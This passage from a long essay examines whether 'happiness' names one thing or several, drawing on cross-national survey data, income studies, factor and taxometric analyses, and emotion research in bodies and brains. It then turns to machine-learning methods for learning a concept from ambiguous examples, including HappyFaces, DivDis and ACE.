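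On this view, scientists can measure well-being without a general theory of it. They need what Alexandrova calls mid-level theories, which apply to particular kinds of people in particular circumstances. She proposes that children do well when they both develop the abilities they will need later and engage with the world as children should, with curiosity and emotional security. Researchers could use this account to design a study of toddlers, who can't judge their lives as a whole. She also wants researchers to state and defend the value judgements behind their measures, which would make it harder to choose a definition just because data for it already exist.

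Critics reply that the meaning of the words may stay the same. A host who says "everyone is here" means everyone on the guest list, without giving "everyone" a new sense. The stranger on the pavement could likewise be talking about one small part of well-being. Guy Fletcher argues in *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse* (2019) that explanations less radical than Alexandrova's can account for how people talk. It also seems that the friend could contradict the social worker by saying, "You think she's doing well, but she isn't." Their claims wouldn't conflict if they meant different things by "doing well".

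Another difficulty is comparing benefits across contexts. A town council with money for either a playgroup or a service for elderly people can't choose between them using separate theories of how children and elderly people do well. Alexandrova could answer that a general theory wouldn't help much, since the council would first have to settle which one was true. That may be right in practice, but it leaves open whether one choice would do more good than the other.

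When "happiness" means a state of mind, it is easier to accept that different contexts call for different measures. Dan's doctor can ask about his mood, and his biographer can ask what he thinks of his life, without either having to decide whether he is happy.

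## Happiness in surveys, bodies and brains

Ruth approves of her life but feels little joy, and Dan enjoys most of his days but judges his life a failure. If such people are rare, it hardly matters which of the two we call happy. Surveys can show how common they are, and whether the same things go with a pleasant mood and a good opinion of one's life. Recordings of the body and brain bear on the narrower question of whether pleasant feelings are all of one kind.

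### Rankings that disagree

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers to a single question. Gallup's interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on step 10 and the worst on step 0, and to say which step they stand on. Helliwell and colleagues average the answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland leads with 7.76, ahead of Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica and Sweden. Afghanistan is last of 147 countries, with 1.45. Eight of the top ten are Western industrial countries.

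The same researchers measure positive affect by whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before. Six of the top ten countries on this measure are in Latin America, and only one is in Western Europe. In Gallup's figures for 2024, 92% of Paraguayans had felt enjoyment during much of the previous day and 91% of Senegalese had smiled or laughed a lot, but Paraguay ranks 57th for life evaluation and Senegal 107th.

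Feeling good and not feeling bad also don't always go together. In Kazakhstan, only 47% of people had smiled or laughed a lot, one of the lowest figures anywhere, but only 13% had worried a lot, the lowest figure of any country. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) reports that worry and sadness have each risen by eight percentage points worldwide since 2006, while smiling and laughing have hardly changed. If good and bad feelings were opposite ends of one scale, we would expect laughter to have become less common.

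A sense of meaning follows a third pattern and tends to be higher in poor countries than in wealthy ones. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) reports this difference across 132 countries and attributes it partly to people in poor countries tending to be more religious. In the Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries, a country's GDP per person also appears to be negatively correlated with meaning and purpose, according to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which helps run the study.

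The main ranking in *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines meaning with other things. The study defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. One version of its score averages ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. The table shows this score beside the ladder scores from Helliwell and colleagues for eight of the 22 countries.

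| Country | Life evaluation (0–10) | Place among the 22 | Flourishing (0–10) | Place among the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 1 | 7.04 | 18 |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 3 | 8.19 | 2 |
| United States | 6.82 | 6 | 7.18 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 6.69 | 8 | 6.88 | 20 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 13 | 5.93 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 14 | 8.47 | 1 |
| Turkey | 5.30 | 16 | 6.59 | 21 |
| Nigeria | 4.79 | 18 | 7.82 | 5 |

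Across all 22 countries, the two lists have a rank correlation of about −0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. We can therefore barely predict a country's place on one list from its place on the other.

*Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which uses a different set of countries and questions, gives a different result. It covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019 and reports a correlation of 0.75 between the ladder and another flourishing score. Even there, the three countries that scored highest on the ladder (Denmark, Finland and Switzerland) ranked 13th, 22nd and 12th for flourishing. The newer study covers only 22 countries, deliberately chosen to be varied, so its correlation can't be taken as the world's.

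Countries can also look alike when the question uses the word "happy". Gulf News' *World's happiest countries* reports that 85% of Indonesians and 84% of Dutch people told Ipsos they were happy, though the two countries are 1.6 points apart on the ladder.

### What predicts each measure

The cross-prediction test checks whether facts about one kind of happiness also hold for another. Results from Helliwell and colleagues allow a version of this test across countries. They use the same six factors to predict life evaluation, positive affect and negative affect: GDP per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity, and perceptions of corruption. Together, these explain about 76% of the variation in life evaluation across countries and years, but only 43% of the variation in positive affect and 35% in negative affect.

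GDP accounts for part of the difference. When the other five factors are held constant, a doubling of GDP per person goes with a rise of about 0.2 points on the ladder and no detectable change in positive affect. Healthy life expectancy also predicts only life evaluation. Having someone to count on predicts both measures about equally well once we put them on the same scale, and freedom predicts positive affect more than twice as strongly as it predicts life evaluation. Emotions differ less between countries than life evaluations do, so there is less variation to explain.

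When Helliwell and colleagues add positive affect to the list of predictors, it strongly predicts life evaluation, and the estimate for freedom falls by half. They infer that freedom improves people's opinion of their lives partly by making their days more pleasant. The same pattern could appear if people in a good mood simply gave more positive answers to every question. To test this, they split each country's respondents at random and used one half's answers about freedom, support, generosity and corruption to predict the other half's life evaluations. The estimates shrank by less than 6%, so individuals' passing moods can't explain much of the pattern, though habits of answering shared across a whole country still could.

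### The dispute about income

*High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) started a well-known debate about money by finding that income was related differently to people's evaluations of their lives and to their daily feelings. In more than 450,000 responses from Americans, answers to the ladder question kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with roughly the same improvement. Reports of yesterday's feelings improved too, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Income and education were more closely tied to life evaluation, while health, loneliness, smoking and caring for someone else were relatively better predictors of daily feelings.

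Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year*, got a different result with a phone app. The app asked 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their average feelings improved with income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two men then reanalysed the app's data, with Barbara Mellers helping to settle their disagreement. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they examined the least happy, middling and happiest people at each level of income, rather than just the average. Among roughly the least happy 15%, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people, feelings kept improving, and for the happiest group the rise became steeper.

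Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers trace the original disagreement to the survey questions. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Someone who goes from cheerful to delighted answers yes both times, so once most people are answering yes, the measure has almost no room to rise. Such questions detect unhappiness better than they distinguish degrees of happiness.

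So most people's feelings do keep improving with income, as their life evaluations do. The first test failed largely because its yes-or-no questions were too coarse, and other cross-predictions could fail for the same reason. The positive affect scores of Helliwell and colleagues also come from yes-or-no questions. But a ceiling is unlikely to be the whole reason GDP fails to predict those scores, because most countries are much poorer than the level at which the Americans' answers flattened.

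The association is also weak. At household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, the median feelings in the app's data differed by only about 5 points out of 100, and none of these analyses shows that money caused the difference. The researchers defined the least happy 15% by their position in the distribution, and every distribution has a lowest 15%, so they are not a separate kind of person.

### How closely the answers agree in one person

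Two measures can rank countries differently even if they rank the people within each country in the same order. The most cheerful countries are not the ones that rank highest on the ladder question, but within every country, the more cheerful people might still be the ones who think well of their lives. To find out, we need both answers from the same people.

*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 197,036 people in the Global Flourishing Study. Respondents said how happy they usually felt, how satisfied they were with life as a whole, and where they stood on Cantril's ladder. On average across the 22 countries, usual happiness correlated at 0.71 with life satisfaction and 0.59 with the ladder. The questions about meaning correlated less strongly with life satisfaction (0.52) and the ladder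 (0.41).

These figures are high for single questions, but they still allow many exceptions. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.59 means that about 30% of the people in the happier half by usual feelings are in the lower half on the ladder. In a survey of this size, that would be nearly 30,000 people with Dan's combination and as many with Ruth's. Many of them would be close to the middle on both questions, so a slightly different answer on another day would have moved them out of the group.

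Errors of this kind make two things look less alike than they are. We correct for them by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. If both questions had a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.59 would become 0.74, and one of 0.71 would become 0.89. If both reliabilities were 0.7, the correlation of 0.71 would become slightly more than 1, and random error would account for all of the apparent difference between how happy people feel and how satisfied they are.

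Other influences push the correlation up. People answered all these questions in one interview on the same scale from 0 to 10, and some people favour high numbers whatever the question. The average correlation between life satisfaction and the other eleven questions about flourishing was 0.24 in Kenya and 0.72 in Hong Kong. Happiness might be more unified in Hong Kong, or people there might be more inclined to give every question a similar number.

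The two questions about life as a whole also differ from each other. Life satisfaction correlated more strongly than the ladder with other aspects of flourishing in 217 of 242 comparisons. One explanation is that a ladder suggests rank and wealth. *The problem with 'happiness'* (Bradford, 2025) describes an experiment in which people thought more about health, family and relationships when researchers took the ladder out of the question. Padgett and colleagues therefore expected the ladder to have the stronger links with freedom from money worries, but life satisfaction had the stronger link in 14 of the 22 countries. Their interviewers had also mentioned the ladder before the other questions, so the image alone cannot explain the differences they found.

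Indonesians report good feelings but place only in the middle on the ladder. Padgett and colleagues note that Indonesia also scores high on life satisfaction, which is a judgement, as the ladder is. This changes how we should read the contrast, because "life evaluation" may itself cover more than one thing.

The Global Flourishing Study could support a much better cross-prediction test than any so far, because it is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. Researchers could identify people who repeatedly gave Dan's answers and people who repeatedly gave Ruth's, and see whether the two groups' health, work and friendships develop in the same way.

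### One factor or several

Psychologists disagree about how to summarise correlations like these. Bradford quotes David Yaden of Johns Hopkins University, who says that emotional well-being correlates with social ties, while life satisfaction correlates with material circumstances such as salary. She also quotes Sonja Lyubomirsky of the University of California, Riverside, who says of happiness and the other components of well-being, "They almost always go together." Factor analysis, which groups questions rather than people, has supported both views.

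The stronger evidence for separate components comes from research that did not rely on a single questionnaire. In *Discriminant Validity of Well-Being Measures*, Lucas, Diener and Suh (1996) asked people about their life satisfaction and their good and bad feelings. In some of their studies, they repeated the questions weeks or years later and collected ratings from people who knew the participants. Life satisfaction remained distinguishable from both kinds of feeling, and good feelings from bad ones. If the differences between the measures were only noise, they should have vanished when time had passed or someone else gave the ratings.

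A larger study during the Covid-19 pandemic, *Inner Harmony as an Essential Facet of Well-Being*, gave 12,203 people two questionnaires, one on "mature happiness", which centres on inner harmony, and one on PERMA, the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A model in which one general factor explained all 23 questions fitted the answers badly, scoring 0.83 on an index with a maximum of 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A model with a separate factor for each questionnaire scored 0.88, and the two factors correlated at 0.78.

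The two-factor model therefore fits better than the one-factor model, but neither meets the usual standard. The match between the factors and the questionnaires is also suspicious. Moving the questions on positive emotion and happiness to the factor for mature happiness made the fit worse. The questionnaires may measure different things, or people may answer questions similarly when the questions share a format and style of wording.

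Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Well-Being*, found hardly any difference between PERMA and an older model that combines life satisfaction with good and bad feelings. Among 517 adults, the underlying factors for the two models correlated at 0.98. In what amounts to a cross-prediction test, the researchers also related each model to 24 character strengths, such as hope and gratitude, and found much the same pattern for both.

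A correlation of 0.98 makes it hard to argue that the two models describe different kinds of well-being. It does not show that feelings and judgements are the same, because each model combines several components, including pleasant feelings, and overall scores can match closely even when the components within them are very different from one another. Seligman replied that he had never meant his five elements as a rival kind of well-being, only as the components of well-being.

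A general factor can also arise without a single underlying state of mind. In a self-sustaining network like Bishop's, good moods, friendships and success rise and fall together, so a factor analysis would produce one strong dimension. It would give the same result if a single cause, such as a good temperament, produced all of them. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher would have to change one part, for example by helping lonely people find friends, and see whether their moods and success also improved.

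### Kinds of people or differences of degree

Factor analysis doesn't settle whether happy people form separate groups. Taxometrics, a family of techniques, was designed to test this. Suppose people answer three questions about their happiness. We sort them by their answers to the first, divide them into slices, and calculate how strongly the other two answers correlate within each slice. If there are two separate groups, and the answers are uncorrelated within each, the slices at either end will contain mostly one group and show little correlation. The middle slices will contain both groups, so a correlation will appear there. If people differ only by degree, the correlation should be about as strong in every slice.

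Real data rarely give such a clean result, so researchers now simulate two populations, one with groups and one without, that otherwise resemble their sample, and measure which one's pattern is closer to the real one. *Dimensions over Categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that had used this comparison. Findings in favour of differences of degree outnumbered those in favour of types by five to one. The evidence as a whole did not favour types in any of the 17 areas examined, though a few conditions, including autism and problem gambling, remained plausible exceptions.

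Haslam and colleagues also looked at 185 findings from studies that had not used simulated comparisons. Studies that had used them were nearly five times as likely to find differences of degree rather than types, even after controlling for subject matter. Many of the types reported in the older work were probably products of the method, much as k-means will split an even spread of points in two.

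Most of this research concerned mental disorders and personality, so it bears only indirectly on happiness. The findings still make it unlikely that people divide sharply into the happy and the unhappy, or into a Ruth type and a Dan type. However, taxometric techniques count both a single bell-shaped cluster and a flat range as differences of degree, so they cannot show whether the people we call happy cluster around a centre.

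### Looking for a bodily signature

If happiness were one state, we might expect the body to respond to it in a characteristic way. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies. Experimenters had induced emotions in healthy adults, for example with films or imagined scenes, while recording heart rate, sweating and other automatic bodily responses. About 59% of the measures increased on average, but the pattern of responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses to the same emotion also often varied considerably between studies, and how experimenters had induced the emotion explained little of that variation.

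Experimenters use the word "happiness" for different feelings, which may be one reason it lacks a consistent bodily signature. *The bright side of words*, which presents ratings of emotional words in Spanish, cites earlier research in which contentment tends to lower heart rate and reduce sweating, while amusement increases sweating and breathing activity. If half the sessions labelled "happiness" made people contented and the other half amused them, with equal and opposite effects on sweating, the average change would be zero, and happiness would appear to have no effect on sweating. However, the evidence for separate signatures comes from scattered individual experiments, and the larger review found much the same inconsistency within each emotion.

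Happiness could still be one thing even if no bodily signature of it were found, because a test of bodily responses can only detect unity that shows in the body. The heart responds to what the body is doing, so it beats quickly in a happy dancer and slowly in a happy person lying in a hammock. Similarly, chairs are one kind of thing even though they can be made of steel, oak or plastic and share no material.

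### Reading emotions from brain activity

Several teams have trained computer programs to recognise emotions in brain scans, and the results could be taken as evidence that emotions are distinct kinds. In *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, Saarimäki, Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2016) scanned people as they watched short films or imagined emotional situations. A program trained on the scans distinguished happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise more accurately than chance. It still did so when the researchers trained it on films and tested it on imagined scenes, or trained it on some people and tested it on others.

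That transfer is a cross-prediction within happy feelings, since what the program learned about happiness from films held to some extent for happiness from imagination. The two therefore have something in common in the brain. A second experiment, reported in *Multivariate Neural Biomarkers of Emotional States Are Categorically Distinct* (Kragel and LaBar, 2015), suggests finer divisions. It used films and music to induce several states, including contentment and amusement as separate categories. Patterns of brain activity predicted which category a film or piece of music belonged to, and differences in how pleasant or exciting the films and music were did not fully explain the differences between the patterns.

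We should be careful about inferring clusters from either success, because a program trained on labels can learn a boundary wherever people draw one. Suppose we take baths spread evenly from cold to hot and label every one above 35 degrees "warm". A program trained on these labels will soon classify new baths almost perfectly, though nothing in the water changes suddenly at 35 degrees.

In *Comparing Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches to Emotion Categorization in the Human Brain, Body, and Subjective Experience*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) analysed three datasets, covering brain activity, bodily responses and people's own reports of their experience. With each dataset, they trained one program on examples labelled by emotion and gave a clustering program the same data without labels. The clusters did not consistently match the emotion categories, even where the first program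 could recognise those categories. Success at decoding an emotion label is therefore poor evidence that the data form a cluster matching that label.

The mismatch does not prove that the categories are unreal either. A clustering program groups data by the largest differences, and people's brains and bodies differ in many ways unrelated to what they feel. A program might sort recordings of lullabies and marches by whether the singer is a man or a woman, but the two kinds of song would still be different. As with the dolphins, the clusters depend on which features are chosen.

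Another reason to be cautious about the patterns is that they are statistical summaries, as Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2017) point out in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions*. The pattern a program uses to recognise happiness need not appear in full in any single happy moment. The program could recognise some happy moments by one feature and others by a different one, as somebody might recognise some members of a family by the nose and others by the gait.

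These experiments all concern feelings that last seconds or minutes. They don't show whether the brain state of someone amused by a film has anything in common with that of someone who thinks her life has gone well. To find out, a researcher could train a program to recognise pleasant feelings from brain activity, then test it on people who were judging their lives, some with Ruth's combination of answers and some with Dan's. If the program picked out Ruth only when she happened to feel cheerful, it would be detecting her feelings rather than her judgement of her life.

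### Pleasant feelings in videos and stories

Researchers can also look for kinds of happy feeling in people's own reports. Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-Report Captures 27 Distinct Categories of Emotion Bridged by Continuous Gradients*, showed 2,185 short videos to 853 people. Some viewers described their feelings in their own words, some chose from a list of emotions, and others rated the videos on scales such as pleasantness. The researchers needed 27 dimensions to account for the differences that viewers reported consistently. These included amusement, joy, calmness and satisfaction, all of which we might call happiness.

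Cowen and Keltner's "27 categories" are 27 separate ways in which responses varied, not 27 clusters. Responses shaded into one another, for instance from calmness through the appreciation of beauty to awe. Colour varies along three dimensions without falling into three groups, and emotions could likewise vary in 27 ways without any gaps. The videos also limited what viewers could feel, since a clip lasting a few seconds may amuse someone but will seldom leave her satisfied with her life.

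Kamiloğlu, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) did search for clusters in a later experiment in Amsterdam, and found far fewer. For *What Makes Us Feel Good?*, they asked 165 people to tell stories from their lives about 22 positive emotions, which produced accounts of 3,592 events. A program then grouped the transcripts by their language, without information about which emotion each story described. Only amusement, interest, lust and tenderness formed distinct clusters. Simply Psychology's *Beyond Happiness* reports that awe, gratitude and inspiration overlapped with other emotions, and that the storytellers were young Dutch adults.

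Stories about amusement might form a cluster just because the tellers keep saying "funny". To address this, the researchers removed emotion words from the transcripts and ran the analysis again. The materials are published as *Revised Scripts and Data For Text Analysis* (2024). The influence of subject matter is harder to remove. Stories about lust involve a lover, while stories about tenderness often involve a child or a pet, so a program could separate them by subject even if the feelings were alike. Gratitude can arise in almost any setting, which might be enough to stop it from forming a cluster. The analysis does find clusters in the language of the stories, but it would take a further argument to show that the feelings themselves form clusters.

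Researchers again find more kinds when they use labels than when they use clustering. *fNIRS Evidence for Recognizably Different Positive Emotions* describes earlier work in which people rated how they saw the situations that had caused 13 positive emotions, including contentment, joy and serenity. Researchers could identify the emotion from those ratings alone more often than by chance. The emotions can differ on average like this and still overlap too much to form 13 clusters, just as men's and women's heights differ on average but overlap too much to form two.

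The choice of emotions also affects what we can learn about happiness from such research. *More than just smiling*, a study of facial expressions that also covers 22 positive emotions, left out feeling calm or peaceful because those states last longer than a typical emotion. That makes sense for studying expressions, but lasting calm is close to what Haybron means by happiness. We can therefore learn more from such a list about brief pleasures than about whether someone is a happy person.

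Even four clearly distinct pleasant feelings could belong to one larger group, just as robins and pigeons are distinct but are both birds. To test this, researchers would need to add stories about boredom, grief and ordinary afternoons, then see whether the pleasant stories are closer to one another than to the rest. They would also need to check whether what they learn about one pleasant feeling holds for another. If tenderness and amusement each made people more patient for the next hour, and an equally absorbing but neutral task did not, that would be a reason to think the two feelings share more than the name "happiness".

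## Learning a concept from ambiguous examples

Suppose we want a program to learn the word "happy" from examples. Each example records whether a person's life evaluation is high or low, whether their affect is high or low, and whether a human labeller called them "happy" or "unhappy". The examples include only people who are high on both, all labelled "happy", and people who are low on both, all labelled "unhappy".

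Four rules fit all of these examples. They give different results only for people like Ruth, who approves of her life but feels little joy, and Dan, who feels a lot of joy but disapproves of his life.

| Rule for "happy" | Ruth (high evaluation, low affect) | Dan (low evaluation, high affect) |
|---|---|---|
| High evaluation | happy | unhappy |
| High affect | unhappy | happy |
| Both | unhappy | unhappy |
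| Either | happy | happy |

The two facts allow four kinds of people, and the examples settle the label for two of them. Each of the other two kinds could get either label, so only four rules fit the examples. These examples are underspecified, meaning that they fit several concepts equally well.

More examples of the same sort won't help the program choose between the four rules. All four predict every new label correctly, so if the program starts by giving each a probability of a quarter, the probabilities are still a quarter after a million examples. Two well-chosen questions are enough, because labelling Ruth eliminates two of the rules, whatever the answer, and labelling Dan then leaves one.

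The number of rules that fit the examples grows quickly as we add features. If the examples also recorded whether people found their lives meaningful, and all three facts always matched, there would be six kinds of mixed case and 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit. Some of these are odd, such as a rule on which gaining a sense of meaning can make someone unhappy. Excluding every rule on which an improvement can make a person less happy leaves 18. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can't separate all 18 rules.

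### Noise and ambiguity

Random mistakes by labellers are a different problem, and more data do solve it. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and among eleven only about 0.03%. Repeating the questions about Ruth and Dan would remove the noise from their labels too. Repeating the questions about people who are high on both measures only makes us surer that those people are happy, which all four rules already implied.

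Ambiguity is also harder to notice. If we test the program on new examples in which the two facts still match, all four rules score 100%. A program that learned affect when we meant evaluation would get every mixed case wrong, but if those made up 10% of the test, it would still score 90%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that average scores on new kinds of data can hide such failures.

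### A smiling face and the word HAPPY

In 2022 the company Aligned AI turned the problem into a public test called HappyFaces. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces the word SAD. An algorithm trained on them might learn to recognise expressions or to read text, since the labels fit both.

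The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, which include smiling faces with the text SAD and unsmiling faces with the text HAPPY. It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person could then choose between them by labelling a single conflicting image.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. A lower mix rate gives the algorithm less evidence that there are two features to separate. By the earlier estimate, about 30% of people are mixed cases on usual happiness and the ladder, but someone who teaches the word with only clear examples could easily leave them all out.

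HappyFaces scores an algorithm by the average accuracy of its two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. An algorithm that has learned only one rule, and gives it as both classifiers, scores exactly 0.75, whichever of the four rules it learned. On the half of the test images where the face and words match, both classifiers are right, so the average accuracy is 100%. On the other half, the expression and the text require opposite answers, so only one classifier is right and the average accuracy is 50%. Guessing at random on these conflicting images also gives a score of 0.75 on average.

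Aligned AI's own methods set the record in 2022, scoring 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. If they made no mistakes on matching images, they classified about 85% of conflicting ones correctly. Their average score over mix rates from 0 to 30% was 0.903, measured as an area under the curve and scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1. That is about 60% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

A program could attempt the task by sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters, matching two of them to the labelled images, and building the classifiers by giving the other two opposite labels. But as with the brain data, the clusters might reflect other differences, such as hair or lighting. At a mix rate of 10%, each kind of conflicting image would also make up only about 5% of the collection.

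HappyFaces is also easier than the problem with happiness because anyone looking at the images can see what the two candidate features are. A smile in a photograph is at best a sign of affect. Life evaluation doesn't appear in the images, so no method for separating their features could discover a rule based on it.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Training the same program several times from different random starting points rarely uncovers the rival rules. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) tried this on simple artificial data and got nearly identical classifiers, although other classifiers fitted the training data perfectly and disagreed on other inputs. They then added a penalty to encourage classifiers for which the small changes to the input that most affected one would not affect the others. The rules "high evaluation" and "high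 affect" are independent in this way, since improving Dan's opinion of his life changes only his evaluation.

Aligned AI compared its methods with DivDis, an algorithm introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each a classifier. Every head must reproduce the labels in the training data. On unlabelled data, training pushes the heads towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. A penalty also discourages each head from giving nearly everything the same label.

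Lee and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. One head might learn to classify the photographs by animal and another by background. DivDis then obtains labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the two heads.

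Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because one head could reverse another's predictions on the unlabelled images while both still depended on the background. Two heads that always make opposite predictions are not independent, since each prediction determines the other.

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues used pictures of birds in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary classifiers trained separately. On two image tasks, DivDis did better with four labels for new images than two other methods did with 128.

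If the four kinds of people are equally common, DivDis with two heads would favour "high evaluation" and "high affect" as rules for "happy" over "both" and "either". The first two rules are independent of each other, but "both" and "either" are not, because anyone who satisfies "both" also satisfies "either". If the labeller meant "both", the labels for Ruth and Dan would show that each head was wrong about one of them, but neither head would have learned the right rule. Extra heads can help in principle. Lee and colleagues used 20 in a simple two-dimensional problem to cover the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. In later experiments on harder problems, however, using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

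### Selective disagreement

Independence is the right goal only at certain mix rates. Two independent classifiers that each answer "happy" half the time will disagree on half the images. If the mix rate is 10%, the correct pair disagrees on only 10% of the images, so DivDis penalises it. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a similar method, D-BAT, which makes classifiers differ as much as possible on new data. It therefore works best when every unlabelled example is a mixed case.

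A successor, ACE, needs only a lower limit for the mix rate. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at Aligned AI, introduced it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). With two classifiers and a limit of 10%, ACE by default finds the 5% of unlabelled images that the first classifier is most likely to call happy and the second unhappy, and the 5% where the reverse is most likely. Training then makes the classifiers disagree more confidently on those images, without pushing them to disagree on the rest. The correct pair of classifiers gets the best possible score as long as the limit is no higher than the true mix rate for each kind of disagreement.

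Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% on six sets of images and text. ACE with a limit of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, and ACE with a limit of 50% did best from 50% upwards. The 50% version did badly at lower rates because it forced disagreement where the two concepts agreed. DivDis was at its best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. HappyFaces wasn't among the six datasets, so we can't tell from these results how far ACE would improve on the 2022 record.

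Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit is a weakness. They can estimate it by raising the limit until the method's errors increase sharply, but they used the true answers to help decide what counted as a sharp increase. Their classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. In the happiness example, one classifier could use affect while the other uses an accidental difference between the labelled and unlabelled people, such as the length of their descriptions.

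ACE also tends to place boundaries where there are few examples. Daniels and colleagues defend this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which they take to imply that human concepts have gaps between them. This seems reasonable for birds and backgrounds but more doubtful for happiness, because research on related traits mostly finds differences of degree. Without a gap between high and low affect, ACE has less evidence for where to place the boundary, even if affect and evaluation are clearly distinct.

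Other successors try to do without a collection of unlabelled mixed cases. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to train for disagreement without a separate unlabelled dataset. Scimeca (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, used an image generator to create the missing combinations of features. At certain stages of its training, the generator could produce new combinations even though the features were correlated in its training images. With written descriptions of people, we can make up mixed cases ourselves, as with Ruth and Dan, but someone still has to label them.

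### Finding the right cases to ask about

A large AI model may already represent feelings and judgements separately before anyone teaches it our use of "happy". Researchers look for such representations with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. But a probe's training examples can also leave the intended concept ambiguous. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often recognise a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that only accompany it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes separated pairs of concepts consistently until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, then got worse. Usual happiness and the ladder correlate at 0.59, slightly above that level. Another method in the comparison still worked at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts, so the limit depends partly on the method's assumptions.

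Active learning is a common way to reduce the number of labels a program needs. The program requests labels for the cases it is least sure of. This can fail badly when examples are ambiguous. A program that has learned to equate happiness with affect will be confident that Dan is happy and Ruth is not. It will request labels for people whose feelings are middling, and those labels may never reveal its mistake. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with artificial data. The program in that paper was wrong across a large region but so confident there that it requested labels elsewhere.

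Their remedy uses the source of each example, such as the country or camera a photograph came from. The program averages its uncertainty over the examples from each source and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages, which are more likely to contain unfamiliar combinations. For happiness, the source could be a person's country. Life satisfaction is much less closely tied to other aspects of flourishing in Kenya than in Hong Kong, so mixed cases should be easier to find among Kenyans. Comparing rival rules is a more direct way to find such cases, because the rules classify Ruth and Dan differently from the start.

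### When labellers mean different things

So far there has been one right rule, which the examples failed to reveal. Now suppose half the labellers use "happy" for a high life evaluation and half use it for high affect. Half of them label Ruth "happy", and half label Dan "happy". The standard error of each percentage is 5 points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. More labels therefore bring each percentage closer to 50%. Nobody thinks Ruth is half happy, though, so this figure describes neither group's judgment, just as the average of two separate clusters describes neither cluster.

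A majority vote can also fail to recover what most labellers mean. Suppose 40% of labellers go by evaluation, 40% go by affect, and 20% require both. Only 40% call Ruth happy and only 40% call Dan happy, so the majority labels both of them unhappy. The program learns that happiness requires both evaluation and affect, a rule that 80% of the labellers reject.

A program trained on majority labels can learn a rule that no labeller holds. If a third of labellers judge happiness only by evaluation, a third only by affect and a third only by meaning, a person with any two of these features gets a "happy" label from two thirds of them, while a person with just one gets it from one third. The program therefore learns that happiness requires at least two of the three.

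In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether labellers fall into groups when they judge sentences. They showed people two sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. People answered on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs of sentences with an average of 39 ratings each.

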